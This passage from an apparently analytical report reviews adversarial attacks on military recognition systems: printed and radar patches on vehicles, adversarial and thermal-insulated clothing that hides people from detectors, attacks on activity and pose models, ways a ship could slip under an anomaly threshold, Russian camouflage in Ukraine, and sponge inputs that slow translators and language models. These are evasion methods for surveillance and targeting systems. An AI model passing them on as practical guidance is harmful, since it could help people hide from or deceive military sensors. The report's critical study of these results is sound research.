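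One of these requirements, printable colours, was less of an obstacle than expected. Restricting the pattern to colours the printer could produce made it stronger against three of six pixel-by-pixel networks and weaker against some other models. Fading inks spoil a pattern if the attacker ignores them, but they do not reliably protect against an attacker who measures the printer first.

The team then printed the decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A photograph does not record absolute size, so a small car close to the camera can fill the same number of pixels as a real one seen from a drone. None of the 21 pairs of photographs at equivalent heights within the simulated range showed a successful attack on the detector. This puts an upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted about 12%, so the physical test does not contradict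 it. At a true rate of 12%, 21 failures in a row would happen about once in 15 attempts.

The limit is probably too tight because it treats the 21 pairs as independent. They came from only seven camera positions, which the team's own analysis elsewhere treats as the independent units. With seven trials instead of 21, the same calculation gives a limit of 35%. The only success came from a closer position that the team excluded because it was below the simulated range of heights. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, where surface finish, air and motion all differ.

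### Radar reflectors and dimmed ships

A printed pattern has no effect on radar, which responds to shape and material, not colour. The RAND team therefore tested corner reflectors, metal corners that send a radar pulse back towards its source and appear as bright spots in a SAR image. They trained a detector to find and identify the MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, then simulated the radar signal from a reflector 1 ft wide and added it to the images.

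| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining the detector on such images | 56% |

RAND concluded that reflectors are a poor tactic, because the defender can retrain the detector and because bright spots lead to a closer look from another sensor or a person. The second reason is stronger, since the retraining result covers only one size of reflector, always at the centre of the vehicle, and the detector had trained on examples of exactly that. An opponent who saw the defence working could change the number, size or position of the reflectors, and RAND expected that larger ones could hide a vehicle completely. Unlike with the patches above, nobody computed the reflectors' shape to fool a network. They mostly cover the vehicle with glare, which would trouble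 a human analyst as well.

A newer approach darkens the target instead of adding a bright spot. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) computed a pattern that subtracts brightness from the area of a ship. They scaled it to the ship's brightness so that the result looks less like tampering, and tested it on 100 radar images with full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv5-M.

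| Measure | Unaltered images | With the attenuation patch |
|---|---|---|
| mAP@0.5 | 97.9% | 37.2% |
| Share of ships missed | 4% | 41% |
| False ships per image | 0.04 | 1.02 |

The patch both hid ships and created false ones, about one per image. It reduced mAP more than three older patch methods did, the strongest of which left it at 64.0%. But the team placed its own patch on the ships and the older ones at random positions, so the comparison favours the new method. The paper also reports that the altered images fooled versions of YOLO that the team had not used to create them.

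These attacks all altered finished image files. To carry one out physically, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University propose transmitting a jamming signal that would combine with the ship's echo and produce exactly the computed dimming in the processed image. They have not tried it. The 2022 RAND report noted that such transmitters need to track the radar very accurately. It also argued that an opponent able to insert false signals anywhere in a radar image could deceive the analyst as well as the network, and would have little reason to fool only the network. The Fudan results do not answer that argument, so RAND's judgement that attackers lack practical ways to exploit radar recognition networks still stands. The results are, however, evidence against the networks themselves being robust, since a ship detector that scored nearly 98% lost most of its accuracy to a change meant to be hard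 to see.

### Camouflage for people and networks at once

Most computed patches look strange, so a pattern that hides a truck from a network may attract a soldier's attention. In October 2026, news reports described a Chinese camouflage that was said to fool both people and networks. One report, *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI"; Antipov, 2026), identifies the source as a paper that researchers at Tsinghua University and Peking University published in *Nature Communications* on 26 October. They call the system CephCam, after cephalopods such as octopuses and cuttlefish. Cameras record the surroundings, software computes a pattern that matches the background and misleads detectors, and screens on the vehicle display it. When the surroundings change, the software can compute a new pattern.

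The main evidence comes from digital images of cars in six settings, including city, forest, desert and snow, with 1,000 images per setting. Antipov reports that copying the background colours hid the car from people but did not reliably hide it from networks, and that CephCam did better than the methods it was compared with. The researchers also tested people, which studies of patches seldom do. In one experiment, 107 volunteers rated how well the cars blended in. In another, 112 volunteers searched for cars in landscapes. They found fewer of the CephCam cars, and took longer to find them, than with the strongest alternatives.

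A pattern computed for one network worked less well against other networks, the same transfer problem that limits digital attacks. Computing it against several detectors together made the drop in performance smaller. The physical prototype was a one-twelfth scale model Land Rover with three OLED screens, and a separate server with ten graphics cards did the heavy computing. A full-size vehicle would need screens that stay bright in direct sun and survive mud and branches. It would also have to match several backgrounds at once, because a drone overhead sees it against the ground while a soldier at the roadside sees it against the trees.

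## Can people and their behaviour be misread in the same way?

A car roof is flat and rigid, so a pattern on it changes little as the car moves. People turn, sit down, cross their arms and crease their clothes, and they differ from one another far more than cars do. Early physical attacks on object detectors avoided this difficulty by targeting mainly stop signs, which all look alike.

### Hiding a person from a camera

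Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, believed they were the first to attack person detection in this way. They computed a pattern about 40 cm square that a person could hold in front of the body on a piece of cardboard. They had the weights of the target detector, YOLOv2. They first pasted the pattern onto people in Inria, a civilian collection of pedestrian photographs, and counted how many the detector still found.

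| Pattern pasted onto each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the score for "person" | 78% |
| Computed to lower the score for "person" and for any object together | 39% |
| Computed to lower the score for any object | 26% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the team used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. The weakest of the computed patterns was designed to lower only the score for "person", and it tended to make the detector switch to a different label from its list. One of the team's other patterns came to resemble a teddy bear. A pattern that someone carries can therefore change the label as well as remove the box.

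Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy of the pattern. They judged the film by eye and gave no success rate. They found that the copy had to be held in the right place on the body. The pattern did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes how later teams moved the patterns from paper to T-shirts. Others then covered whole outfits, because a pattern on the chest stops working once the wearer turns sideways. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several generations of these patterns by dressing a digital model of a person in each one and pasting it into street pictures from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. Some of the team work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, but the scenes are civilian. Their own pattern looks like ordinary camouflage.

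In the main test, the 2019 patch hid the person from YOLOv5 in 12.6% of pictures. Random camouflage that nobody had optimised hid the person in 12.8%, so the patch that started this line of research now does no better than chance colouring. Part of the reason is its size, since repeating it over the whole outfit raised its success to 62.1%. The new camouflage reached 97.5%. A separate test varied the distance between the camera and the person:

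| Clothing | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 patch | 1.4% | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| The new computed camouflage | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |

At 9 metres, the detector missed nearly a third of the people in random camouflage because they were small in the picture. Compared with random camouflage, the computed pattern therefore raised the miss rate by 79 percentage points at 3 metres but only 29 at 9 metres. The test raised the camera by no more than 30 degrees, so it provides no evidence about a drone overhead, whose camera would show mostly a person's head and shoulders.

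Wang's team then had the camouflage made into real clothes. They report success above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its outdoor-style test more fully. Two actors wore a printed shirt and trousers and turned in circles about 4 metres from a camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of frames. That rate is high for a known detector, but it comes from two men of similar age and height, at a distance where most soldiers would already have noticed them.

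### How much the attacker must know about the detector

Work funded by the US Air Force suggests that an attacker without the right detector would do much worse. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) tested patches computed on YOLOv2 against models the attacker had not seen. The score is average precision on the Inria photographs, and 100 again means full agreement with the detector's own boxes on unaltered pictures.

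| Detector | Random noise patch | The 2019 patch | The team's best patch on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known) | 92 | 25 | 16 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 92 | 35 | 34 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 71 |
| DETR, a transformer detector | 78 | 51 | 51 |

Against the largest YOLOv5, the computed patches cost only 7 to 11 points more than random noise did.

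The team also ran one of the more careful physical tests in this field. They stood life-size cardboard figures of celebrities in a laboratory with fixed lighting and showed each patch on a screen in front of the figure, so that every patch appeared in the same place, at the same size and on the same "person". The patches generally became less effective as the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away, but the detector's scores jumped unpredictably at some distances. Bagley and colleagues conclude that physical attacks tend to be erratic. They also tried the patches on unseen detectors in this set-up and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Researchers rarely report such failures, so the published success rates for physical transfer are probably too optimistic.

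Attack success does not rise or fall steadily as detectors get newer. Wang and colleagues computed camouflage on YOLOv8 and found that it succeeded 75.8% of the time against YOLOv5, 63.2% against YOLO26 (released in 2026) and 97.2% against FCOS, an older design. A comparison in *VFACamou* (2026) found that an earlier clothing attack, UV-Attack, succeeded only 5% or 22% of the time against YOLOv9, depending on the version of the attack. An opponent who does not know which detector is in use could have a success rate anywhere in that range.

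### Thermal cameras

Much military surveillance of people happens at night, with cameras that record heat. These cameras don't record colour, so the attacker has to change the apparent temperature of parts of the body. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace this work from a board of small light bulbs, which they used against YOLOv3 in 2021, to insulated clothing. Their latest outfit looks like an ordinary coat to the eye, but has insulating pieces hidden inside in an arrangement computed on a 3D model.

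The team attacked YOLOv9, which it had retrained on thermal street scenes from California. Eight volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, in ordinary clothing, in clothing with randomly placed insulation and in the computed outfit. The team extracted 6,000 images from 100 videos.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Randomly placed insulation | 27% | 23% |
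| Computed arrangement | 80% | 77% |

The computed arrangement accounts for more than 50 percentage points of the effect. Hiding more body heat would not have worked as well, since Zhu and colleagues had found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. Fog lowered success only slightly, to 75%, and the outfit still succeeded 78% of the time after five hours of wear.

The attack has limits that soldiers would often meet. Success fell to 61% when a standing wearer crossed their arms over the pattern, and it dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. The team also expects the pattern to lose contrast above about 30 °C, because the insulation is then nearly as warm as the body. Their detector discarded any box with a score below 0.7. A lower threshold makes the attack harder, and an operator looking for infiltrators at night might well accept the extra false alarms it brings.

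The same outfit did much worse against detectors that the team had not used to compute it. Computing a new one on three detectors together recovered much of the loss:

| Unseen detector, real clothing | Computed on YOLOv9 only | Computed on three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 50% | 68% |
| YOLOv11 | 42% | 63% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39% | 68% |
| DINO, a transformer detector | 19% | 57% |

A 57% success rate against an unfamiliar detector is a more serious result than Bagley's, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. Neither team tested at the ranges where military thermal cameras normally work. A long lens could make a pattern effective from farther away, as it could for patterns on vehicles.

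### Recognising what a person is doing

A man with a raised arm may be waving, throwing something or taking aim, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single frame. Activity models therefore need to represent change over time.

Video models take in a whole clip as one block of numbers. Sixteen colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million values. Some networks slide small filters across time as well as across the picture. Recurrent networks process frames in order and carry a summary forward, and transformers extend their attention to regions in other frames. A model may also use optical flow, a map of how each point has moved between two frames.

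The FGSM formula stays the same for video, with x now standing for the whole clip. By the square-root rule from the linear scorer, 16 frames give the attacker four times the advantage over random noise that one frame does, if the model's weights stay the same size. The attacker can use this advantage to make the change to each frame fainter. In 2018, Inkawhich and colleagues extended FGSM to clips in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, attacking a model that combined ordinary frames with optical flow.

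In a recurrent network, changing one frame can also affect how the network interprets later ones. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) exploited this in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. With full knowledge of the model, they changed its answer for 59.7% of videos by altering a single frame in each. The videos came from UCF101, a collection of web clips showing 101 activities, such as sports and playing musical instruments.

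Live surveillance is harder to attack because the attacker does not know where the system will cut the stream into clips. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with perturbations that made a video classifier err on chosen activities more than 80% of the time while leaving other activities largely unaffected. In many cases the same perturbation worked on every frame. This is an integrity attack, since an operator would see a system that handled nearly everything correctly. The models in these experiments are old, and the percentages may not hold for the transformers that have largely replaced them.

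Pose models use much less data. Software first reduces each person to a skeleton of, say, 25 joints with three coordinates each, which makes 4,500 numbers over 60 frames. A common type of network links each joint to its neighbours in the body and to itself in the next frame. Suppose that such a model scores "carrying a tool" 1.5 higher than "aiming", and that moving any one coordinate by 1 cm in the right direction reduces this margin by 0.0004. Moving all 4,500 coordinates this way reduces the margin by 1.8, which changes the label. Random errors of the same size would typically change the margin by only 0.03. Pose software often misplaces joints by a centimetre or more, so a person checking the skeleton would have little reason to suspect an attack.

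The human body limits what an attacker can change, however, because bones keep the same length and joints move continuously. Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) built such constraints into a targeted attack in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* and still fooled leading models of the time. An attack like JSMA, which changes a few values by large amounts, would fit these constraints poorly, since a wrist that moves half a metre between frames looks wrong to anyone.

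Radar detects movement through the Doppler effect. A hand moving towards a 77 GHz radar at 2 metres per second raises the frequency of its echo by about 1,000 hertz, while the slower torso raises it less. When these speeds are plotted against time, walking, crawling and waving produce different shapes, which an image network can classify. In *Investigating the Significance of Adversarial Attacks and Their Relation to Interpretability for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition Systems*, Ozbulak and colleagues (2021) attacked such networks, trained to recognise gestures. They could change a network's answer by altering only the blank padding that brought each recording up to a standard length. Because such a network relies partly on padding, it is a poor basis for judging a person's intentions.

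Nearly all of these attacks changed data after the sensor had recorded it. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) is an exception, showing that flickering light in a real scene could mislead a video classifier. Physical attacks on pose and radar models would require the person to move differently, or something in the scene to distort the skeleton or the radar echo. The digital results show little about how hard that would be.

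### What a wrong label means for the person

UCF101 has no label for "armed" or "hostile". A model can be trained to detect weapons, though a spade or a tripod may resemble one at low resolution. "Hostile" is a judgement about whose side someone is on and what they intend, neither of which is visible, so a model that outputs it reproduces the guesses of whoever labelled its training data.

A person labelled this way usually cannot know about the label or contest it, and might be followed, detained or shot at because of it. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Farmers and guards also carry rifles, so a rifle alone does not settle whether someone may be attacked, but a "hostile" label on a screen leaves out that doubt. How far operators rely on the label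 is a separate problem.

None of the experiments above tested whether an attack could make a bystander look armed. The teddy bear result and the 80% error rate on chosen activities suggest that such label changes are possible in principle, but both involved only civilian labels. An opponent might want to make bystanders look armed to provoke a strike on civilians, or to surround real fighters with false ones.

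Being missed can also be dangerous, because a crew that uses a detector to check for civilians before firing may not count a person without a box. In Zhu's experiment, randomly placed insulation hid people in about a quarter of the frames. Something similar might happen by accident to people wrapped in blankets on a cold night, although the weak effect of full insulation suggests that it would depend on how the heat showed through.

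### Judging the movement of ships

Ship-traffic models use tracks from coastal radar, patrol aircraft and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Svenmarck and colleagues describe several ways to learn what is normal. One model learned the usual speeds near a port, and another predicted where a vessel would go next from its position and direction. Others estimated how common each combination of position and movement is, which exposes ships that cross the lanes, travel against the traffic or go unusually fast. More recent models looked for loitering, impossible movements and false ship types.

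The Swedish paper discusses adversarial examples only for images and reports no attack on a vessel model. How such an attack would work therefore has to be inferred from the models. Suppose that ships in a certain lane travel at 12 knots on average, with a standard deviation of 2 knots, and that their distance from the centre of the lane has a standard deviation of 0.5 nautical miles. A simple model measures how unusual a ship is by

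score = ((speed − 12) / 2)² + (distance from centre / 0.5)²

and alerts an operator when the score exceeds 9.

| Ship | Speed | Distance from centre | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary freighter | 13 knots | 0.2 miles | 0.4 | No |
| Survey ship almost stopped over a cable | 1 knot | 0 | 30.3 | Yes |
| Survey ship that leaves the lane | 12 knots | 2 miles | 16 | Yes |
| Survey ship that slows moderately | 6.5 knots | 0 | 7.6 | No |
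| Survey ship that slows less and drifts | 8 knots | 1 mile | 8 | No |

The last two ships deviated where it was useful and stayed below the threshold. At 6.5 knots, the survey ship takes 4.6 hours to cover 30 miles of cable instead of 2.5, which gives it two extra hours without an alert. Its captain would not need the formula, and could gradually learn the limits by watching which ships in their own fleet attract a patrol aircraft, much as an attacker learns from a black-box classifier's answers. A model that also measured time spent in the area might catch the slow ship, but the captain could then make several ordinary passages instead.

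An attacker can also raise a false alarm about someone else. Under the collision regulations, a motor vessel must normally give way to another that crosses from its starboard side. Small boats that keep crossing in front of a tanker from that side could push it out of its lane, and a model that assesses each ship separately would flag the tanker. The false alarm could embarrass the tanker's owner or lead a navy to board the wrong ship. Svenmarck and colleagues recommended that future models take into account surrounding vessels and how they interact, which would help in this case.

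Falsifying position reports is different from exploiting a weakness in the model, although the two are easy to confuse. An AIS transmitter can broadcast a false position, and the system does not authenticate the message. If the false track follows the lane, the model is right to call it normal, and an officer with a paper chart would reach the same conclusion. One test is whether the model would raise an alert if given the true positions. If it would, the attacker has falsified the data, and if not, the attacker has found a weakness in the model.

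A forger may need both skills, since some models look for impossible movements, such as a crude false track that jumps across a headland. But the countermeasures differ. A radar contact can expose a false report, because the ship is not where its transmitter places it. For the survey ship at 6.5 knots, radar would only confirm the report.

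## Have such attacks been used in war?

During the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have altered aircraft, trucks and ships in ways that seem intended to defeat machine vision. Public reporting up to November 2026 contains no evidence that anyone computed these alterations against a neural network, and no measurement of how often they worked.

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed that the Russian air force had laid old tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95MS strategic bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone, an online military outlet, reports in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that strike aircraft received tyres too, and says it was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse an attacker.

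Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of concealment in a 2024 discussion of AI targeting, quoted by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore may well have seen test results in her position, but in the quoted remark she gives no figures, names no model and does not claim that any weapon missed. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reports that Central Command officials confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles, but Moore's quoted words do not support that. Some long-range missiles find their targets by comparing the camera view with a stored picture, which does not require a neural network. Tyres might spoil that comparison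 too, but this would tell us little about detectors.

### Stripes, house fronts and dummies

Photographs that appeared in late May 2026 showed heavy Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks, some with white zebra stripes and others with white leaf-like swirls painted over the usual dark green, according to The War Zone. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Ukraine had recently stepped up its drone attacks on supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front. *Тактика от 100 години*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian summary of an article in *The Telegraph*, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

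The stated purpose of the zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine comes from bloggers, not officials. A Russian military blogger described them under one photograph as "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

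Volný's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) describes photographs of two small anti-submarine ships at Kronstadt with house fronts painted on their hulls and stripes on their gun turrets. According to the Czech article, nobody has verified the paint's effect in combat.

In November 2026, the Ukrainian monitoring channel Exilenova+ published a video of what it took to be dummy firing positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks, and says there is no reliable data on whether they work. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026), the channel was guessing that the dummies target AI-guided drones. A human pilot could also mistake a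 mannequin for a soldier, so the dummies do not depend on a weakness of neural networks.

| Measure | What the pictures show | Who explained the purpose | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on parked aircraft, from 2023 | Old tyres on wings and bodies | A US official and outside commentators | None published |
| Painted trucks, from May 2026 | Stripes or swirls over most of the vehicle | Pro-Russian bloggers and outside experts | None published |
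| Painted warships, 2026 | House fronts and stripes | Outside analysts | None published |
| Dummy firing positions, reported in November 2026 | Mannequins and mock machine guns | Ukrainian monitoring channels | None published |

Measuring the effect of the stripes would require comparing losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and knowing how many of the drones relied on software to find their targets. Ukraine may be able to work this out from its drones' video, but it has good reason to keep the answer secret. A spokesman for Brave1, the government's military technology programme, told RFE/RL that both sides were continuously adapting, but said he had "no comment on the specifics".

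### Unfamiliar or adversarial?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND define adversarial attacks narrowly, as techniques that analyse a network's parameters to calculate changes that cause a misclassification. Nobody has shown that the stripes or tyres meet this definition. NIST's broader definition includes alterations made without computation, so a striped truck is an adversarial example if the paint makes a deployed model err, but nobody has measured whether it does.

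Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium said that patterns missing from the training data "would certainly have an effect" on a detector. He expects the models to have learned cues such as forest green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles.

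De Cubber also said that military detectors might be especially easy to confuse this way because their developers want them to be narrow. A model that has learned to find military buses, for example, should not also find school buses. If developers respond to the stripes by lowering the confidence threshold for an attack, the detector will also accept more civilian trucks as targets, which use the same roads.

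The linear scorer that illustrated FGSM (10,000 pixels, weights of ±0.01, a score of +1.5 for the carrier) shows how an unfamiliar change differs from a computed one. If paint changes 5,000 of the pixels by 0.5 each, in directions unrelated to the weights, the score typically shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 × √5,000, or about 0.35, up or down with equal probability. The scorer would almost always still classify the carrier as a vehicle. If the attacker could choose the best direction for each pixel, changes of the same size could lower the score by 25.

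The example makes the detector look more reliable than it is, because real networks respond to shapes such as wheels and cabs, and the stripes cut across those shapes. Experiments with random patterns have had mixed results. A random patch on a car's roof greatly impaired detection in Woo and Lee's digital test, while random camouflage seldom hid a person in Wang's test. Neither test involved a truck covered in stripes, so the effect of the Russian paint could be small or large.

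### How long each kind of trick lasts

Using unfamiliar paint requires no knowledge of the opponent's model, and the paint may work against every detector that was not trained on it. It stops working once developers add it to the training data. Humphreys thinks retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". The swirls may already be part of that cycle.

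*The Economist*, in an article that the Argentine news site Infobae published in Spanish, points out that striped trucks will appear in training data once there are enough of them. Detectors can then learn to recognize them, so a few striped trucks might stay hidden for longer than a whole fleet.

A computed pattern depends on one model or a few similar ones and often transfers poorly to others, so an update to the detector might spoil it even if the developers had never seen it. But an attacker who obtained the new weights could compute another, because retraining on one pattern does not remove the other fragile features that a network uses. Someone who paints stripes has to guess again after each update, and may never learn whether the paint was the reason a truck survived.

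Computed patterns may also take longer to notice, particularly if they look like ordinary camouflage. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a defender would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install a software update, but that the time needed to notice the attack was "highly variable" and depended partly on luck. Zebra stripes are easy to notice, and newspapers around the world showed them within days of the first photographs.

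Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that a decoy's false signature may exploit "a window of first exposure", but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as false. He fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys.

### Thermal cameras and human pilots

The stripes may also fail against drones whose models have not been retrained. Business Standard notes that many drones carry several sensors, including thermal cameras, which paint may barely affect. A truck's engine and mechanical parts give off the same heat whatever colour the truck is. Tyres laid on an aircraft might work better against a thermal camera, because they cover part of its metal skin.

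Most combat drones also still have a human pilot, who is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else. According to Vesti.bg, the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express wrote that the paint would probably have little effect on a pilot, except perhaps psychologically, and that a pilot using a thermal camera might not even notice it. The War Zone suggests that the paint could even help Ukraine, which could train drones to look for the pattern because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

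These objections are convincing where a pilot is already watching the road, but less so for the Hornet, the US-made attack drone that Russian bloggers blame for many of the strikes. RFE/RL reports that the Hornet's operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack without further control. One person could therefore supervise several drones at once.

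Brave1's spokesman said that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Human approval reduces the risk of attacking the wrong vehicle but does little about missed ones, because the operator is never asked about a truck that the software didn't flag. If the stripes help at all, they probably do so while the software is searching for targets, as The War Zone also assumes. Once an operator has selected a truck, high-contrast stripes might even make it easier for the drone to follow.

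### Are cheaper tricks better?

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that an attacker often has cheaper, more practical and more effective options than a computed attack. Their evidence included a Jeep test with printed patches. They also reported that they could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that some published results were "cherry-picked". However, their most direct comparison of computed attacks with simple tricks used speech.

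In their scenario, one side intercepts the other's voice messages and uses a neural network to identify the speaker. The sender wants to prevent this while still being understood by a human recipient. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways and measured how often the network still identified the right person.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
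|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise, too faint to hear | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A recording's sampling rate is the number of sound measurements it contains per second. Cutting it by 10% made identification much worse, and listeners did not notice the difference. Anyone with basic audio software could do this without knowing anything about the network.

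The comparison understates the power of the computed attack, though. Zhang's team used a method that Carlini and Wagner had designed to fool transcription software, and tested it on a network that recognises speakers. Against transcription software, the method was far more powerful and could succeed every time, with about a minute of computing for each second of audio. In one example, software transcribed an altered recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although it sounded the same as the original.

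The 70% figure therefore measures how much an attack on one task incidentally disrupts another. RAND overstates the result in concluding that even an omniscient attacker does worse than one who adds static, because an omniscient attacker would have computed the noise against the speaker-recognition network itself.

RAND's practical objection is stronger. When the team played an altered clip into a microphone and transmitted it by radio, background noise defeated the attack. The team also described a newer attack, FAKEBOB, in which the attacker only needs to be able to query the target model. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through a loudspeaker, but in experiments of this kind the loudspeaker usually stands next to the microphone in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks on speech systems "could be approaching operational relevance", which is more cautious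 than their headline finding.

The simple tricks are also easier to detect and undo. In a statistical plot of the recordings, the slowed, quietened and static-filled clips formed clearly separate groups, while the computed noise was much harder to tell from normal speech. The eavesdropper could also convert every recording to the same low sampling rate, or train the network on many rates. Like the zebra stripes, the simple tricks are cheap and potentially very effective, but only until the opponent notices them. RAND's test compares the tricks on first use, so it does not show which is the better investment over a long war.

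### What changes when fewer people check

*The Economist* expects tricks like the striped paint to become more common as AI takes over more of pilots' work. Ukraine aims to produce ten million drones in 2026, far more than it could expect to have skilled pilots for. Maurin argues that deception should now target "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision", as well as the enemy commander. His company would benefit if armies agreed. He acknowledges that he has proposed, but not observed, the effect on automated classifiers, and that not every targeting chain is automated.

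Neither argument is specifically about computed patterns. Less human review increases the value of any trick that a person would see through, including plain stripes. Computed patterns would become more useful relative to simple tricks only if retraining kept defeating the simple ones and the attacker could obtain the model.

Access to an enemy's model may be easier to get in Ukraine than RAND assumed in 2022. A drone that finds targets by itself must carry its network on board, and some drones come down without exploding. If Russian engineers could read the weights from one, they could design an adversarial pattern with full knowledge of the model. Encryption might stop them, and the weights might be out of date by the time the pattern was ready. The pattern would also have to work outdoors on a truck, where mud could cover part of it.

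## How can an input slow, flood or disable a system?

An availability attack can succeed even while many of the system's answers are right, whereas stripes on a truck or a dummy soldier at the roadside can work only by making a detector wrong. An input can require so much computing that the answers arrive too late, add so many false objects that the tracking software or the analyst falls behind, or cause errors so often that people stop using the system.

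### Sponge examples

Some inputs make a neural network do far more computation than others of the same size. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for the inputs that require the most computation, and named them sponge examples because they soak up time and energy.

These attacks worked best against translation software. A translator first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With common English lists, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but a single typing mistake turns it into seven. The model then writes the translation one token at a time, using the source text and the translation so far, and stops only when it produces an end marker. A short text that splits into many tokens and leads to a very long translation therefore takes far more computation than an ordinary sentence.

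On one English-to-German model, short sponge examples took 24 times as long as ordinary text and used 28 times as much energy. Random strings of the same length used only 1.6 times as much energy as ordinary text, although on one language-understanding task they had half the effect of sponge examples. Researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translator without knowledge of the model, by measuring response times and keeping the slowest texts. A 50-character input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Sponge examples sent to a model without such measurements had much less effect, using 1.6 to 3.3 times the resources of ordinary text.

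Armed forces that run intercepted messages through translation software are more exposed to these attacks through that software than through cameras, because the opponent writes the messages. The 2020 models are old, but the weakness persists. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites a report that one harmless-looking prompt made a recent language model produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Capping output length limits the damage but cuts off some long, genuine answers.

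Shumailov's team had much less success with images. An image network usually resizes every picture to the same dimensions and then performs the same number of multiplications on it. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so the team computed pictures that left fewer zeros inside the network. On a simulated chip of this kind, energy use rose by only 1% to 3%, and on real graphics processors the difference was too small to measure reliably. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried the same idea on the YOLO detector in *Phantom Sponges*, but it failed because the network produced few zeros to begin with.

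Shumailov and colleagues suggested that a sponge example might make a missile with a neural-network tracker lose its target, but their image results give little support for this. A step after the network is a better candidate for this kind of attack.

### The step that removes duplicate boxes

A YOLO-type detector proposes thousands of candidate boxes for every frame, up to 25,200 in YOLOv5 at the usual image size. Most have scores near zero, and the confidence threshold removes them. A clearly visible tank may still have forty overlapping boxes, which non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces to one. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

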